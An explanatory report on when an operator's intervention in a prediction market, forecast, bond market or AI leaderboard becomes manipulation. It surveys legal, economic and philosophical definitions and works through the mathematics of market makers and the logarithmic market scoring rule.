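# When an Operator's Intervention in a Market, Forecast or Ranking Becomes Manipulation

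## What can the operator of a market, forecast or ranking change?

An information mechanism turns many people's trades, forecasts, votes or test results into a public number that others rely on, such as the price of an election contract or an AI model's place in a ranking. Its operator is whoever runs it, or has the power and the duty to intervene in it. An intervention is anything the operator does that can change the number, from adding money to rewriting a formula. Much of this is ordinary upkeep, but some of it is steering, which means moving the number towards a value the operator prefers rather than the one the participants' information supports. People argue about interventions because upkeep and steering use the same tools.

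Prediction markets are the clearest case. They are exchanges for event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The operator is the company that runs the exchange. The two dominant companies are Kalshi, which runs a US-regulated exchange, and Polymarket, whose largest exchange is offshore. In the year to February 2026, people traded $39.7 billion on Kalshi, roughly 87% of it on sports, and $36.2 billion on Polymarket, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Prediction Markets* (2026).

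A forecasting platform does a similar job without trading. Users enter probabilities, and the platform publishes their average or median, sometimes giving more weight to users with good records.

Bond prices serve as forecasts, although the bond market wasn't built for that purpose. For instance, the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds is a standard measure of the inflation investors expect. A central bank watches that gap and also buys and sells bonds. It counts as an operator in this report because it has the power and the duty to intervene, even though it doesn't run the exchange. A central bank that trades its own currency is an operator for the same reason.

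The last case is the leaderboard that ranks AI models. In one common design, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. In another, every model answers the same test questions. The operator decides which models enter, which questions or votes count, and how to calculate the scores.

Outsiders take these numbers seriously. In *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, lists news media, sports leagues and financial institutions among the users of prediction markets. CNN has a partnership with the prediction market Kalshi, and the essay *When Predictions Become News* imagines where that might lead. In its scenario, the presidential race is tied in October 2028 when one candidate's price surges after a batch of suspicious trades. No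 new poll explains the surge, but CNN covers it in great detail.

### How a price comes to mean a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if the incumbent wins an election, and its price is 40 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of a win is 55% expects to gain 15 cents on every contract she buys, while one who thinks it is 30% expects to gain 10 cents on every contract he sells. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes this as how the market gathers the traders' information into one consensus forecast.

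Treating the price as that forecast is an approximation. The economist Charles Manski objected in 2004 that little theory supported doing this. In response, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) gave conditions under which the price equals the traders' average belief, and showed that the two are usually close in a broad class of models. The gap depends mainly on how much traders dislike risk and how their beliefs are distributed.

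On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders meet in an order book, a list of standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks), each with a price and a quantity. A new order trades against the best standing offers first and, if it is big enough, then against worse ones. The spread is the difference between the highest bid and the lowest ask. Polymarket issues a YES and a NO contract for each event, and a pair of them always redeems for one dollar's worth of a digital currency. Dubach (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* that the two prices should therefore add up to one dollar, and that selling YES is the same bet as buying NO.

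A market maker is a trader or program that stands ready to buy and to sell, and it normally earns the spread. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes the program used by Manifold, a forecasting site where users could give their winnings to charity. The program holds *y* YES contracts and *n* NO contracts, quotes a YES price of *n*/(*n* + *y*), and keeps the product of the two stocks constant from trade to trade. If it holds 60 YES and 40 NO, the price is 40 cents and the product is 2,400. When a buyer pays $35, the program creates 35 contracts of each kind, which brings its stock to 95 YES and 75 NO. It then gives the buyer 63 YES and keeps 32, because 32 × 75 is 2,400. The new price is 75/107, or about 70 cents.

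If the program had started with 600 YES and 400 NO, the same $35 would have moved the price only from 40 to 44 cents. That market would have had more liquidity, meaning that people could trade more without moving the price much. But in the family of automated market makers that Dudík and colleagues studied, the setting that makes prices harder to move also increases the market maker's maximum possible loss.

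Real markets are often thin. Dubach counted 385,198 separate markets on Polymarket over 52 days in early 2026. Near the middle of the price range, the typical gap between the best quote and the midpoint was about 2% of the price, compared with less than 0.1% for heavily traded US shares. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*, from the news service Risk.net, reports patchy trading and unusually large price moves in contracts on financial and economic events. The CFTC's *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026), a proposed rule on exchanges that share an owner with firms trading on them, attributes the thin trading to independent market makers concentrating on the few busiest contracts and neglecting the rest.

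A platform that collects forecasts without trading usually rewards honesty with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she really believes. Under squared error, for example, a forecaster who believes the chance is *p* and reports *r* gets a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. If she believes the chance is 70%, her expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between her report and the outcome, she would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%. An operator who chose that formula would get overconfident forecasts without altering any of them.

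Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of contracts that trade at 70 cents should pay out. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) tested this on 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of games and found that prices matched outcomes almost perfectly in the middle of a contract's life but departed markedly from them close to expiry. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), an analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket data, found that political prices are often too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply. Checking calibration requires many forecasts, so it can't be done on a single contract. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that forecasts are useful, since a forecaster who gives the long-run average for everything is perfectly calibrated.

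### The operator's powers

An operator can change the number in at least six ways.

1. It can pay for liquidity, by funding a market maker or by rewarding traders who keep quotes on the book. Exchanges do a lot of this. In August 2026 CFTC staff issued an advisory about the growing number of filings for such programmes, many of them for event contracts and some of them deficient, as Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update (August 21, 2026)* (2026) reports. The money needn't favour either side of the bet. It still changes how far each order moves the price.

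2. It can trade for its own account, directly or through an affiliated market maker, meaning one under common ownership or control with the exchange. The exchange also decides who may trade, how fast they get data, whose order goes first at the same price and what everyone pays, and it can see orders that the public can't. Kalshi has argued that it is no gambling business because its customers bet against each other and not against a house, a defence that White, in *Prediction markets are booming. Oversight is barely there*, examines. An exchange that trades on its own market makes that harder to say.

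3. It can rule on outcomes. Someone has to decide whether the event happened as the contract worded it, and that ruling, the resolution, determines who gets paid. Traders therefore bet on the ruling they expect, so a doubtful operator can distort a price months before it rules on anything.

4. It can adjust results. If political prices lean towards 50%, a platform could publish figures that a formula has pushed back outwards, which is called recalibration. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* suggests that the subject, the time left and the concentration of trading all bear on how much correction a price needs.

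5. It can set a price outright. A central bank that promises to buy any quantity of bonds at a given yield has more or less chosen the yield, and what traders know then shows up mainly in how much the bank has to buy.

6. It can choose what to test and what to show. For a leaderboard this is most of the job. Markets have their own version: the post *PSA predictions markets often have very low liquidity* describes a Kalshi contract whose displayed odds swung by 20% or more depending only on whether the last trade had happened at the bid or at the ask.

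### From 40 cents to 70 and back

Suppose a thinly traded contract on whether a city council will approve a new stadium is priced at around 40 cents. The best bid is 38 cents, and the offers are 20 contracts at 42 cents, 30 at 55 and 50 at 70. Someone orders 60 contracts at whatever price it takes. The order fills all the offers at 42 and 55 and ten at 70, and costs $31.90. The latest price shown is now 70 cents. A local news site reports that the stadium now looks likely, and a few traders see the jump and raise their bids into the sixties. The operator then pushes the price back to 40 by buying NO or selling YES into those bids.

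This may have been a repair, since a $32 purchase is weak evidence about a stadium and the buyer may have been careless. Other traders might not have fixed the price soon, either. Rasooly and Rozzi ran an experiment on 817 Manifold markets, randomly betting to push the price up or down by 5 percentage points or leaving the market alone for comparison. Prices drifted back, fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets recovered better when they had more traders, more activity or a counterpart on another platform, and the stadium contract has none of these. Its jump was six times as large, which might help the price recover, since Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large shocks are less believable and so fade sooner.

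But the experiment's bets had some lasting effect on the price even though they carried no information. In the paper's model, this happens partly because traders learn from the price they see. An operator's bet at 40 cents would presumably affect the price in the same way, and the operator has more money.

The buyer may also have had inside information. Prosecutors charged a US soldier with using classified information to profit from Polymarket bets on the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. At an event that Brookings reported on, Sam Lazarus of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the real crime was "the leakage of that information on the order book". If the stadium buyer works for a council member, 70 cents was the better forecast, and the operator has removed the only new information the contract's price ever contained.

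We can't tell from the prices alone whether the operator was repairing the price or steering it. We would need to know what the operator knew when it sold, especially whether it had looked up the buyer's identity, which other traders could not do. We would also need to know how it arrived at 40 cents. Suppose a published rule triggers a counter-order after any move of more than 20 cents on less than $100 of trading. That rule would have treated a fall from 40 to 10 in the same way, whereas an operator who only ever counters rises seems to have a view about the stadium. The operator might also hold a position, or have a sponsor who would like the event to look unlikely. Disclosure matters too, because the news site will now report 40% as the traders' opinion when it is largely the operator's.

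How the operator trades also matters. Suppose it offers only 100 contracts at 40 cents. A buyer with real information can take all of them and keep buying at higher prices, so the price can still move. If the true chance is 70%, the operator loses an average of 30 cents on each contract it sold. With an unlimited offer at 40 cents, the operator would still lose money if it were wrong, but the price couldn't rise above 40 cents. Cancelling the buyer's trade would keep the information out of the price without any trading loss to the operator.

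Instead of selling, the operator could have switched the display from the last trade to the midpoint right after the order. With a bid at 38 and an ask at 70, that would have shown 54 cents without any trading by the operator. It could also have paid a market maker to fill the gap in the book. Whether either was manipulation would depend on the same facts about knowledge, motive and rules, even though both look more innocent than selling.

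The result of the council's vote would be weak evidence about the operator's intervention, because events with a 40% chance happen often. A record of several hundred such interventions would be much better evidence, because anyone could check whether the prices before or after them were closer to the outcomes. Even this comparison would show only whether the operator improved the forecasts, and an operator that steered them toward its own preference could still improve them by luck.

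All of this concerns manipulation by the operator, but much of the research is about manipulation by participants, who risk their own money under rules they can't change. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that settles on the price of Bitcoin every five minutes. After the contract launched, Bitcoin trading spiked at settlement times and the price then reversed sharply, which is consistent with traders pushing the price of Bitcoin to win the contract.

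The operator both writes and enforces those rules. US law requires a prediction market to enforce its contract terms and monitor trading to prevent manipulation and price distortion. The CFTC restated these duties in a March 2026 notice in the Federal Register. In its proposal on affiliated firms, the CFTC warns that an exchange may have to "discipline the source of its own revenue" when the suspect trader is its affiliate.

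## What do law, economics and philosophy count as manipulation?

US securities and commodities statutes prohibit manipulation without defining it. Pirrong (2017) writes in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* that there may be more definitions of manipulation than people who have written about it. He quotes a cotton trader who told a US Senate committee that people used the word for anything in the cotton market "that does not suit the gentleman who is speaking".

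Most definitions of manipulation depend on one of four things: why someone acted, how the action affected the market, whether it deceived anyone, or whether it broke a rule announced beforehand. Lawyers and economists wrote these definitions mostly with traders in mind, so it isn't obvious how well they fit an operator. The stadium contract is a useful test case. A $32 purchase raised its price from 40 cents to 70, and the operator then sold until the price returned to 40.

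### Intent

*Manipulation in Political Prediction Markets* (Newman, 2010) sets out the four-part test that US courts and the CFTC use for futures markets. The accuser must show that the accused could influence the price, that they specifically intended to, that the price became artificial, and that the accused made it so. Attempted manipulation requires only the intent and some act in pursuit of it. The stadium operator could move the price, meant to move it and did, so the remaining questions are whether 40 cents was an artificial price and whether the operator intended an artificial price.

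Daniel Fischel and David Ross (1991), in *Should the Law Prohibit "Manipulation" in Financial Markets?*, argued that only bad intent distinguishes a manipulative trade from an honest one. A manipulator's purchase goes through the same exchange as an honest investor's and moves the price by the same amount, so nobody can tell them apart by looking at the trades. Fischel and Ross thought the only sensible definition was a subjective one, in which the manipulator trades in order to move the price, doesn't believe it would move that way otherwise, and profits only from having moved it. They concluded that the law should leave real trades alone, because intent is so hard to prove and such schemes rarely make money. After the manipulator's buying pushes the price up, her selling pushes it back down.

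The part about profit doesn't suit an operator, who may not mind losing money on the sale. It doesn't suit political markets either. Newman describes how, before the 1999 Berlin state election, the headquarters of the liberal FDP emailed party members asking them to buy FDP contracts on a market whose prices appeared daily on newspaper front pages. The price rose until the last newspaper report before the vote and then fell by 30%. The party wanted voters to see a higher price, even if it meant losing money on the trades.

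Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018), in *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, deal with motives like this by treating traders who have an outside interest in the price as a separate category. Their example is an executive whose pay depends on the company's share price at a particular moment. If she buys just before then, they would let the law punish her, because she is unlikely to have an innocent reason for buying at that time. The same reasoning would apply if the stadium operator had a sponsor who opposed the stadium, and the operator sold ten minutes before the sponsor's press conference.

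A sincere operator would probably pass the intent test. In 2018 a federal judge cleared the trading firm DRW, which had placed orders during the window that determined the settlement price of certain interest-rate contracts. DRW knew its orders would pull that price towards its own valuation. But it was willing to trade on every order, and the orders matched its valuation model, so the judge found no intent to create an artificial price. *Market Integrity And Manipulation In Election Prediction Markets* (2024), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, concludes from the case that people who push an election contract towards their honest view of the odds are very unlikely to be manipulating it.

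That is reasonable for a trader, whose view is one among many and who loses money when wrong, but it is less reassuring for an operator. Suppose the operator honestly thinks the stadium has a 40% chance, while the traders, who know the council better, think it has 65%. If the operator sells until the price falls to 40 cents, it is steering the price in good faith, but it is still replacing the traders' information with its own opinion.

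Proving intent is also hard. Jerry Markham, whom Newman quotes, called manipulation in commodity markets "virtually an unprosecutable crime". The CFTC's newer Rule 180.1 requires proof only of recklessness, but the agency must still show that the accused used some manipulative device.

Some scholars look for signs of intent in the trading itself. Wendy Collins Perdue, cited by Newman, suggests that someone who trades to move the price as far as possible is suspect, because an ordinary buyer tries not to raise the price she pays. Ledgerwood and Carpenter (2012), in *A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation*, look for trades made at a deliberate loss that benefit other positions tied to the price. Perdue's sign would appear in every repair an operator makes, since a repair is meant to move the price. Ledgerwood and Carpenter's sign is more useful here, although an outsider would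 have to know what else the operator holds and who pays the operator.

Even knowing an operator's motive for certain would not show how the intervention harmed the market. Fletcher (2019), in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative*, criticizes US regulators for treating genuine open-market trades as manipulative if the trader had a bad motive, without explaining what harm the trades did.

### Effect

Economists have tried to define manipulation by the harm it does. In *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, Kyle and Viswanathan (2008) would call a scheme illegal manipulation only if it makes prices less accurate and the market less liquid. They still require intent, but define it as intent to pursue a scheme that does both kinds of harm.

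Kyle and Viswanathan count trading as manipulation only if it makes prices less accurate and also reduces liquidity, because ordinary, useful trading often does one of these. An informed trader makes the price more accurate, but market makers lose money to her and protect themselves by quoting worse prices to everyone, which reduces liquidity. When a company trades to insure itself against a risk, its orders carry no information and may make the price less accurate, but market makers can profit from them, so they offer better terms. In slides for a 2009 talk, Kyle and Viswanathan reserve the term for schemes that are "unambiguously bad". One of their examples is the Hunt brothers' squeeze of the silver market in 1979 and 1980, which made prices a bad guide to where silver was needed and made other people warier of trading because they risked being caught in a squeeze.

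Fox and colleagues object that this is too narrow because it would exclude a scheme that made prices far less accurate but slightly improved liquidity.

This objection is close to fatal to the definition as applied to operators, because adding liquidity is one of the main ways they can steer a market. Suppose the stadium operator makes the unlimited offer at 40 cents. The market is then as liquid as possible for buyers, but the price can't rise above 40 cents whatever anyone learns about the council. Kyle and Viswanathan's definition doesn't count this as manipulation, even though it is about as complete as steering gets.

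One could ignore liquidity and judge the sale only by its effect on accuracy. If *p* is the true chance of approval, the squared error of a 70-cent price is (0.7 − *p*)² and that of a 40-cent price is (0.4 − *p*)². The first error minus the second is 0.33 − 0.6*p*, so the operator's sale improved the forecast if the chance was below 55% and worsened it if the chance was above. Only someone who already knows *p* can apply this test. It also makes guilt depend on luck, because an operator who sold purely to please a sponsor would be innocent whenever the sale happened to improve the forecast.

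How long the error lasts also matters. Fox and colleagues argue that a distorted price that corrects itself quickly does trivial harm to accuracy and mainly damages liquidity. The Manifold experiment showed that correction can be slow in thin markets.

### Deception

In ordinary speech, manipulating people usually involves tricking them, and the law has sometimes used the word the same way. Fox and colleagues cite *Schreiber v. Burlington Northern* (1985), where the Supreme Court read "manipulative" in one section of US securities law as requiring misrepresentation.

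Philosophers have a broader idea of trickery. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that have ideal settings. Someone manipulates her when he tries to move her levers away from the settings he himself thinks are right for her. He wants her to make a mistake, such as believing something false or fearing something harmless. He needn't lie, because he can mislead her by getting her to give too much weight to a true but minor fact. An honest adviser who turns out to be wrong hasn't manipulated anyone, since he was trying to set the levers correctly.

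*Online Manipulation* (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as covert influence that works by exploiting weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. A person who gives in to a threat knows why she is doing it, whereas a manipulated person believes the decision was her own.

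The stadium operator influences beliefs about the stadium's chances and about whose opinion the price expresses. If the operator sincerely thinks the chances are 40%, then on Noggle's view it isn't tricking anybody about them. But readers of the local news site will take the operator's 40% for the traders'. If the operator relies on that confusion, it is counting on readers to make a mistake, however good its forecast. The influence is also hidden in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense, and it exploits a weakness, which is readers' habit of treating a price as the crowd's view. Most of this complaint would disappear if the operator had labelled its orders as its own.

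In their slides, Kyle and Viswanathan reject deceit as a definition of manipulation. The oil cartel OPEC moves prices without deceiving anyone, and an informed trader may sell a little of what she is secretly buying to hide her plans, which they regard as harmless bluffing. The bluffing objection seems weaker against an operator than against a trader, because people on an exchange expect other traders, but not the exchange itself, to hide what they are doing. The OPEC objection still holds, because an operator could announce that it will keep the price at 40 cents because a sponsor is paying for it. Nobody who read the announcement would be fooled, but they would learn nothing about the stadium from the price.

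### Breach of an announced rule

Friedrich Hayek (1944), in *The Road to Serfdom*, wanted governments bound by "rules fixed and announced beforehand", so that people could foresee how officials would use their powers and plan accordingly. The same principle can be used to test whether an operator followed a rule it had announced in advance. This avoids much of the trouble with the other tests, because an outsider needs only the rule and a record of what the operator did, not knowledge of the operator's intent or the true odds. Traders can also allow for the rule before they bet.

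The rule imagined earlier requires a counter-order after any move of more than 20 cents on less than $100 of trading, so the stadium operator had to act. If the operator had waited until a friend had sold at 68 cents, it would have broken the rule even if it ended up at the same price.

If there is no rule, though, the operator has nothing to breach, so the operator with the widest discretion is the hardest to convict. A vague rule is nearly as bad, because an operator that promises to correct "distorted" prices still has to decide which prices are distorted. An operator can also steer the price by choosing a precise rule for that purpose.

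The tests can therefore give opposite results. An operator might openly hold the price at 40 cents with an unlimited offer, to please a sponsor, under a rule it published in advance. It would fail only the intent test, because it has added liquidity, deceived nobody and kept its word. An operator that sells without disclosing it, because it believes 40 cents is the right price, would pass the intent test but fail the deception test.

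### Artificial compared with what?

Calling a price artificial requires some idea of the natural price. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, repeat an old complaint that courts have defined manipulation circularly. Some courts define manipulation as trading meant to produce an artificial price, and an artificial price as one that results from manipulation.

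In commodity markets there are ways out of the circle. Newman lists five checks that courts and the CFTC have used:

- whether someone has cornered the supply of the physical commodity
- how the futures price compares with the price for immediate delivery
- how it compares with the price on other exchanges
- how the same contract moved at the same time in earlier years
- how the gap between one delivery month and the next compares with earlier years.

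Newman argues that none of them works for an election contract. Elections, like the stadium vote, have no physical supply and no price for immediate delivery, and each happens only once.

Newman dismisses comparisons between exchanges too quickly, arguing that neither price is known to be the true one. In the Berlin case, a second market on the same election took about a week to enrol new traders, so party members couldn't rush in, and the FDP's price there didn't show a similar rise. We can learn something from that difference without knowing the FDP's true prospects.

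Still, many contracts trade in only one place, and there the operator's design helps determine the natural price. In the Manifold example, the same $35 purchase moved the price by 30 cents or by 4, depending on how many contracts the program held, though the buyer knew the same things in both cases. Asking what the price would have been without the operator makes little sense, because the operator decided how far a $35 purchase would move it. The operator's choice of which price to display also matters, since the last trade and the midpoint gave different prices for the stadium contract from the same order book.

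Pirrong defines manipulation as intentional conduct that drives prices away from their competitive level, or further away if they already differ from it. He distinguishes distorting a price from merely moving it, because informed traders and new producers move prices all the time and usually improve them. This definition works well for his main subject, the cornering of physical commodities, where the distortion can be obvious. During two cotton corners in the early 1900s, the US price was so distorted that English spinners shipped cotton from Liverpool to the United States, and the cotton went back to England once the corners ended. Manipulating a thin event contract rarely leaves such clear evidence, and the contract may have too few traders for anyone to estimate a competitive price.

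*Redefining Trade-Based Market Manipulation* (Nelemans, 2008) distinguishes supported price pressure, which helps prices become efficient, from unsupported price pressure, which harms society. On one reading, the stadium operator's selling was supported if it had good reason to think the buyer was careless, and unsupported if it was only doing a favour for a sponsor. Fox and colleagues reply that the definition depends entirely on the word "unsupported" but gives little guidance on what counts as unsupported.

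The CFTC took a different approach in a 1982 case involving the Indiana Farm Bureau. As Kyle and Viswanathan describe it, the decision shifted attention from the final price to whether illegitimate or extraneous factors had shaped it. This seems the most promising approach for operators, who influence every price in some way, because it counts only influence of that kind. One could treat the published design, including its thin liquidity, as the baseline and count only later departures from it. One could also ask whether the operator would have done the same with YES and NO swapped. Neither check requires knowing the right price, but both would miss a design that was tilted from the start.

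### Price support that the law allows

Financial law lets some people move prices on purpose. When a company sells new shares, the banks handling the sale often bid for them in the market to keep the price from falling. This is called stabilisation. Without an exemption, it would look a lot like manipulation, because the banks are buying to affect the price.

In the United States, the exemption is in Regulation M, the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules on trading around share offerings. The banks may bid only to prevent or slow a fall in the price, and never above the offering price. They must notify the exchange before placing a stabilising bid and tell investors that they may stabilise the price. Independent bids at the same price take priority where the exchange's rules permit. The banks may keep only one stabilising bid at a given price in each market, so they can't make it look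 as if there are many buyers.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation has a similar exemption in Article 5. Stabilisation must be public, last for a limited period and stay within price limits, and the banks must report it to the regulator. For newly listed shares, the detailed rules limit it to 30 days and forbid buying above the offering price.

Article 6 fully exempts central banks and certain other public bodies from the regulation when they trade in pursuit of monetary policy, exchange-rate policy or public debt management. The exemption has no price cap or time limit.

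Articles 12 and 13 make an exception for "accepted market practices". A trade that would otherwise count as manipulation is lawful if the trader had legitimate reasons and followed a practice that the national regulator has approved. Before approving a practice, the regulator considers how transparent it is, whether supply and demand can still operate, and how it affects liquidity. Liquidity contracts are the best-known example, and regulators in France and Spain, among others, have accepted them. A company gives a broker a limited amount of cash and shares to buy and sell the company's stock. The broker decides independently when to trade, so the company pays for liquidity without choosing the price.

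None of these provisions covers an exchange that sells its own stadium contracts, but they show what lawmakers have required in similar situations. Interveners other than central banks must accept limits and disclose what they are doing, but no intervener has to prove that its price is more accurate. Under a rule like Regulation M, the stadium operator might have announced an offer of 100 contracts at 55 cents, which would have slowed the rise without pushing the price back to 40. The rule that banks in a share offering may resist only falls wouldn't work well for an exchange. Investors know that the banks are supporting the price, but an exchange that resisted only falls would favour YES in every contract it listed.

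Under a liquidity contract, the company that pays is separate from the broker that trades. That separation is missing when an exchange trades through its own affiliate, the arrangement that the CFTC's 2026 proposal addresses.

### A market whose main product is its price

Macey and Enriques argue that manipulation deserves more attention in prediction markets than in the stock market. The stock market can still raise money for companies and let households save when share prices are somewhat wrong. A prediction market does neither, and hardly anyone uses one to insure against risk, so its only value to the rest of society is the probability it publishes. Manipulation makes that probability less accurate, but they say insider trading usually improves it, so regulators should mostly tolerate insider trading unless the trader breached a duty.

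However, they don't want a large enforcement apparatus. They put the value of all outstanding contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi's US platforms at less than $500 million, compared with about $60 trillion for US shares. They are also not very worried about people who only trade to move the price, because such a trader has to buy at prices she thinks are wrong and loses money to better-informed traders, who correct the price. They worry most about people who can change the event itself, such as a referee or a chief executive whose choice of words is the subject of a bet, and they would bar exchanges from listing contracts on events of that kind.

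The record of markets correcting manipulated prices is mixed. Newman reports that in October 2004 a single trader drove the price of George W. Bush's re-election contract from 54 to 10 in a few minutes, and it recovered within a day. But in 2007 someone spent $10,000 on Hillary Clinton's contract and raised its price by 12 points over two weeks.

More importantly, Macey and Enriques limit this reassurance to ordinary buying and selling "without fraud, monopoly power, or control of settlement". An operator usually controls settlement or chooses who does. It can also cancel the trades of the better-informed people who were supposed to correct it, and avoid paying them.

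## Does paying for liquidity move the forecast?

Paying for liquidity can move the forecast, even though it seems like the most innocent of the operator's powers because the money backs neither side of the bet. For one widely studied automated market maker, we can calculate how far the forecast moves, which depends on a setting the operator chooses and on the market's opening price.

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) gives two reasons why an operator might have to pay for liquidity. First, if one person knows something about an event and everyone else is aware of knowing nothing about it, nobody will take the other side of her bet, so her information never reaches the price. Second, people who care only about money and have already insured themselves against the event shouldn't want to bet with each other, because one trader's gain is another's loss and an offer to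 bet is a hint that the other person knows more. A subsidy helps with both problems because it gives informed people money to win.

### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Hanson's proposal builds on the scoring rules that forecasting platforms use. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gave probability *r* to the actual outcome receives *b* ln *r* plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is a number the operator sets. Like the squared-error rule, it rewards honesty. Hanson proposed that people take turns using one such rule, so that anyone may replace the current forecast with her own if she agrees to pay the previous forecaster the amount due under the rule.

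Suppose *b* is 100 and a trader raises the forecast from 50% to 80%. If the event happens, she gains 100 × ln(0.8/0.5), or $47. If it doesn't, she loses 100 × ln(0.5/0.2), or $92. If the true probability is 80%, she makes about $19 on average.

An operator can run the same rule as a program that sells contracts, and this is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Suppose there are *N* possible outcomes and the program has sold *s*₁ contracts on the first, *s*₂ on the second and so on, each paying $1 if its outcome happens. The program keeps track of a cost function:

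*C*(*s*) = *b* ln(exp(*s*₁/*b*) + exp(*s*₂/*b*) + … + exp(*s*ₙ/*b*))

A trader pays whatever her purchase adds to *C*. The price of outcome *k* is the cost per contract of a very small purchase, which is the derivative of *C* with respect to *s*ₖ:

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ/*b*) / (exp(*s*₁/*b*) + … + exp(*s*ₙ/*b*))

The prices always add up to one dollar. Taking the logarithm of the price formula gives *b* ln *p*ₖ = *s*ₖ − *C*(*s*). If outcome *k* happens, a trader collects $1 for each contract on *k* that she bought and pays the increase in *C*, so her profit is *b* ln(new price of *k* / old price of *k*), the same as under the shared scoring rule.

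When we add up all the traders' profits, the prices in between cancel, so the operator's total loss is *b* ln(final price of *k* / opening price of *k*). The final price can't exceed 1, so if the market opened with every price at 1/*N*, the operator can't lose more than *b* ln *N*. For a yes-or-no question, that is $69 at *b* = 100 and $693 at *b* = 1,000. Hanson (2007) points out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that the loss depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people trade in between.

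We can think of *b* as the price the operator pays for information. If the final prices are right, the operator's average loss is *b* times the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all outcomes, where *p* is the final price and *q* the opening price. Information theorists use this sum to measure how much someone has learned when her probabilities change from *q* to *p*. Going from 50% to certainty is one bit of information and costs the operator 0.69*b*.

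The same payment is the traders' reward for doing research. Suppose the price is 50% and a trader could spend an evening reading the minutes of council meetings. She thinks reading them is equally likely to move her estimate to 80% or 20%. If she doesn't mind risk, she can expect to earn $19 at *b* = 100 and $193 at *b* = 1,000. Many people who wouldn't read council minutes for $19 would do it for $193.

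A larger *b* also makes prices harder to move, for careless and informed buyers alike. If the stadium contract had traded through an LMSR at 40 cents, the careless buyer's $31.90 would have raised the price to 56 cents at *b* = 100, but only to 42 cents at *b* = 1,000. An informed buyer who knew that the right price was 70 cents would need $69 to get it there at *b* = 100 and $693 at *b* = 1,000. She would expect a bigger profit at *b* = 1,000, but she might not have $693, or might not want to risk it on a council vote.

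### Where the price settles

Dudík and colleagues split the error of such a market into three parts. Sampling error is the gap between the truth and the price that traders would reach by trading only among themselves. It exists because the number of traders is limited and each has a noisy estimate. Market-maker bias is the gap between that price and the one the traders reach through the automated market maker. Convergence error is the gap that remains because trading hasn't settled. In their model, sampling error shrinks as more traders join, whatever the operator does. The operator's choice of *b* affects the other two errors. When *b* is small, market-maker bias is roughly proportional to *b*.

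The bias arises because traders dislike risk. Dudík and colleagues assume that traders have exponential utility, so a trader values wealth *W* at −exp(−*W*/*τ*), up to a constant multiple. Here *τ* is the trader's risk tolerance, and doubling it doubles the size of her bets.

It is easiest to work in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 for 50% and 1.386 for 80%. Suppose trader *i* believes in log-odds *ℓ*ᵢ and holds *x*ᵢ YES contracts. Each contract she holds makes her richer if the event happens, so an extra dollar in that case is worth less to her. With exponential utility, holding *x*ᵢ contracts lowers the log-odds at which she would buy another by exactly *x*ᵢ/*τ*ᵢ. She stops buying when this equals the market's log-odds *L*:

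*ℓ*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ/*τ*ᵢ = *L*, so *x*ᵢ = *τ*ᵢ(*ℓ*ᵢ − *L*)

Under the LMSR, the market's log-odds start at their opening value *L*₀ and rise by 1/*b* with every YES contract sold. If the traders hold *X* contracts in total, then *L* = *L*₀ + *X*/*b*. Adding up the traders' holdings and solving for *L* gives

*L* = (sum of *τ*ᵢ*ℓ*ᵢ + *bL*₀) / (sum of *τ*ᵢ + *b*)

The price therefore settles at a weighted average, in log-odds, of the traders' beliefs and the opening price. Each trader's weight is her risk tolerance, and the opening price has weight *b*. The market maker has the same effect as one more trader with risk tolerance *b* whose belief stays at the opening price.

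Suppose the traders all believe the chance is 80% and have a total risk tolerance of 1,000. This means that if they could buy as many YES contracts as they liked at 50 cents, they would buy 1,386 between them. The price settles as follows:

| *b* | Market opens at 20% | Opens at 50% | Opens at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.6% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| 100 | 75.7% | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |

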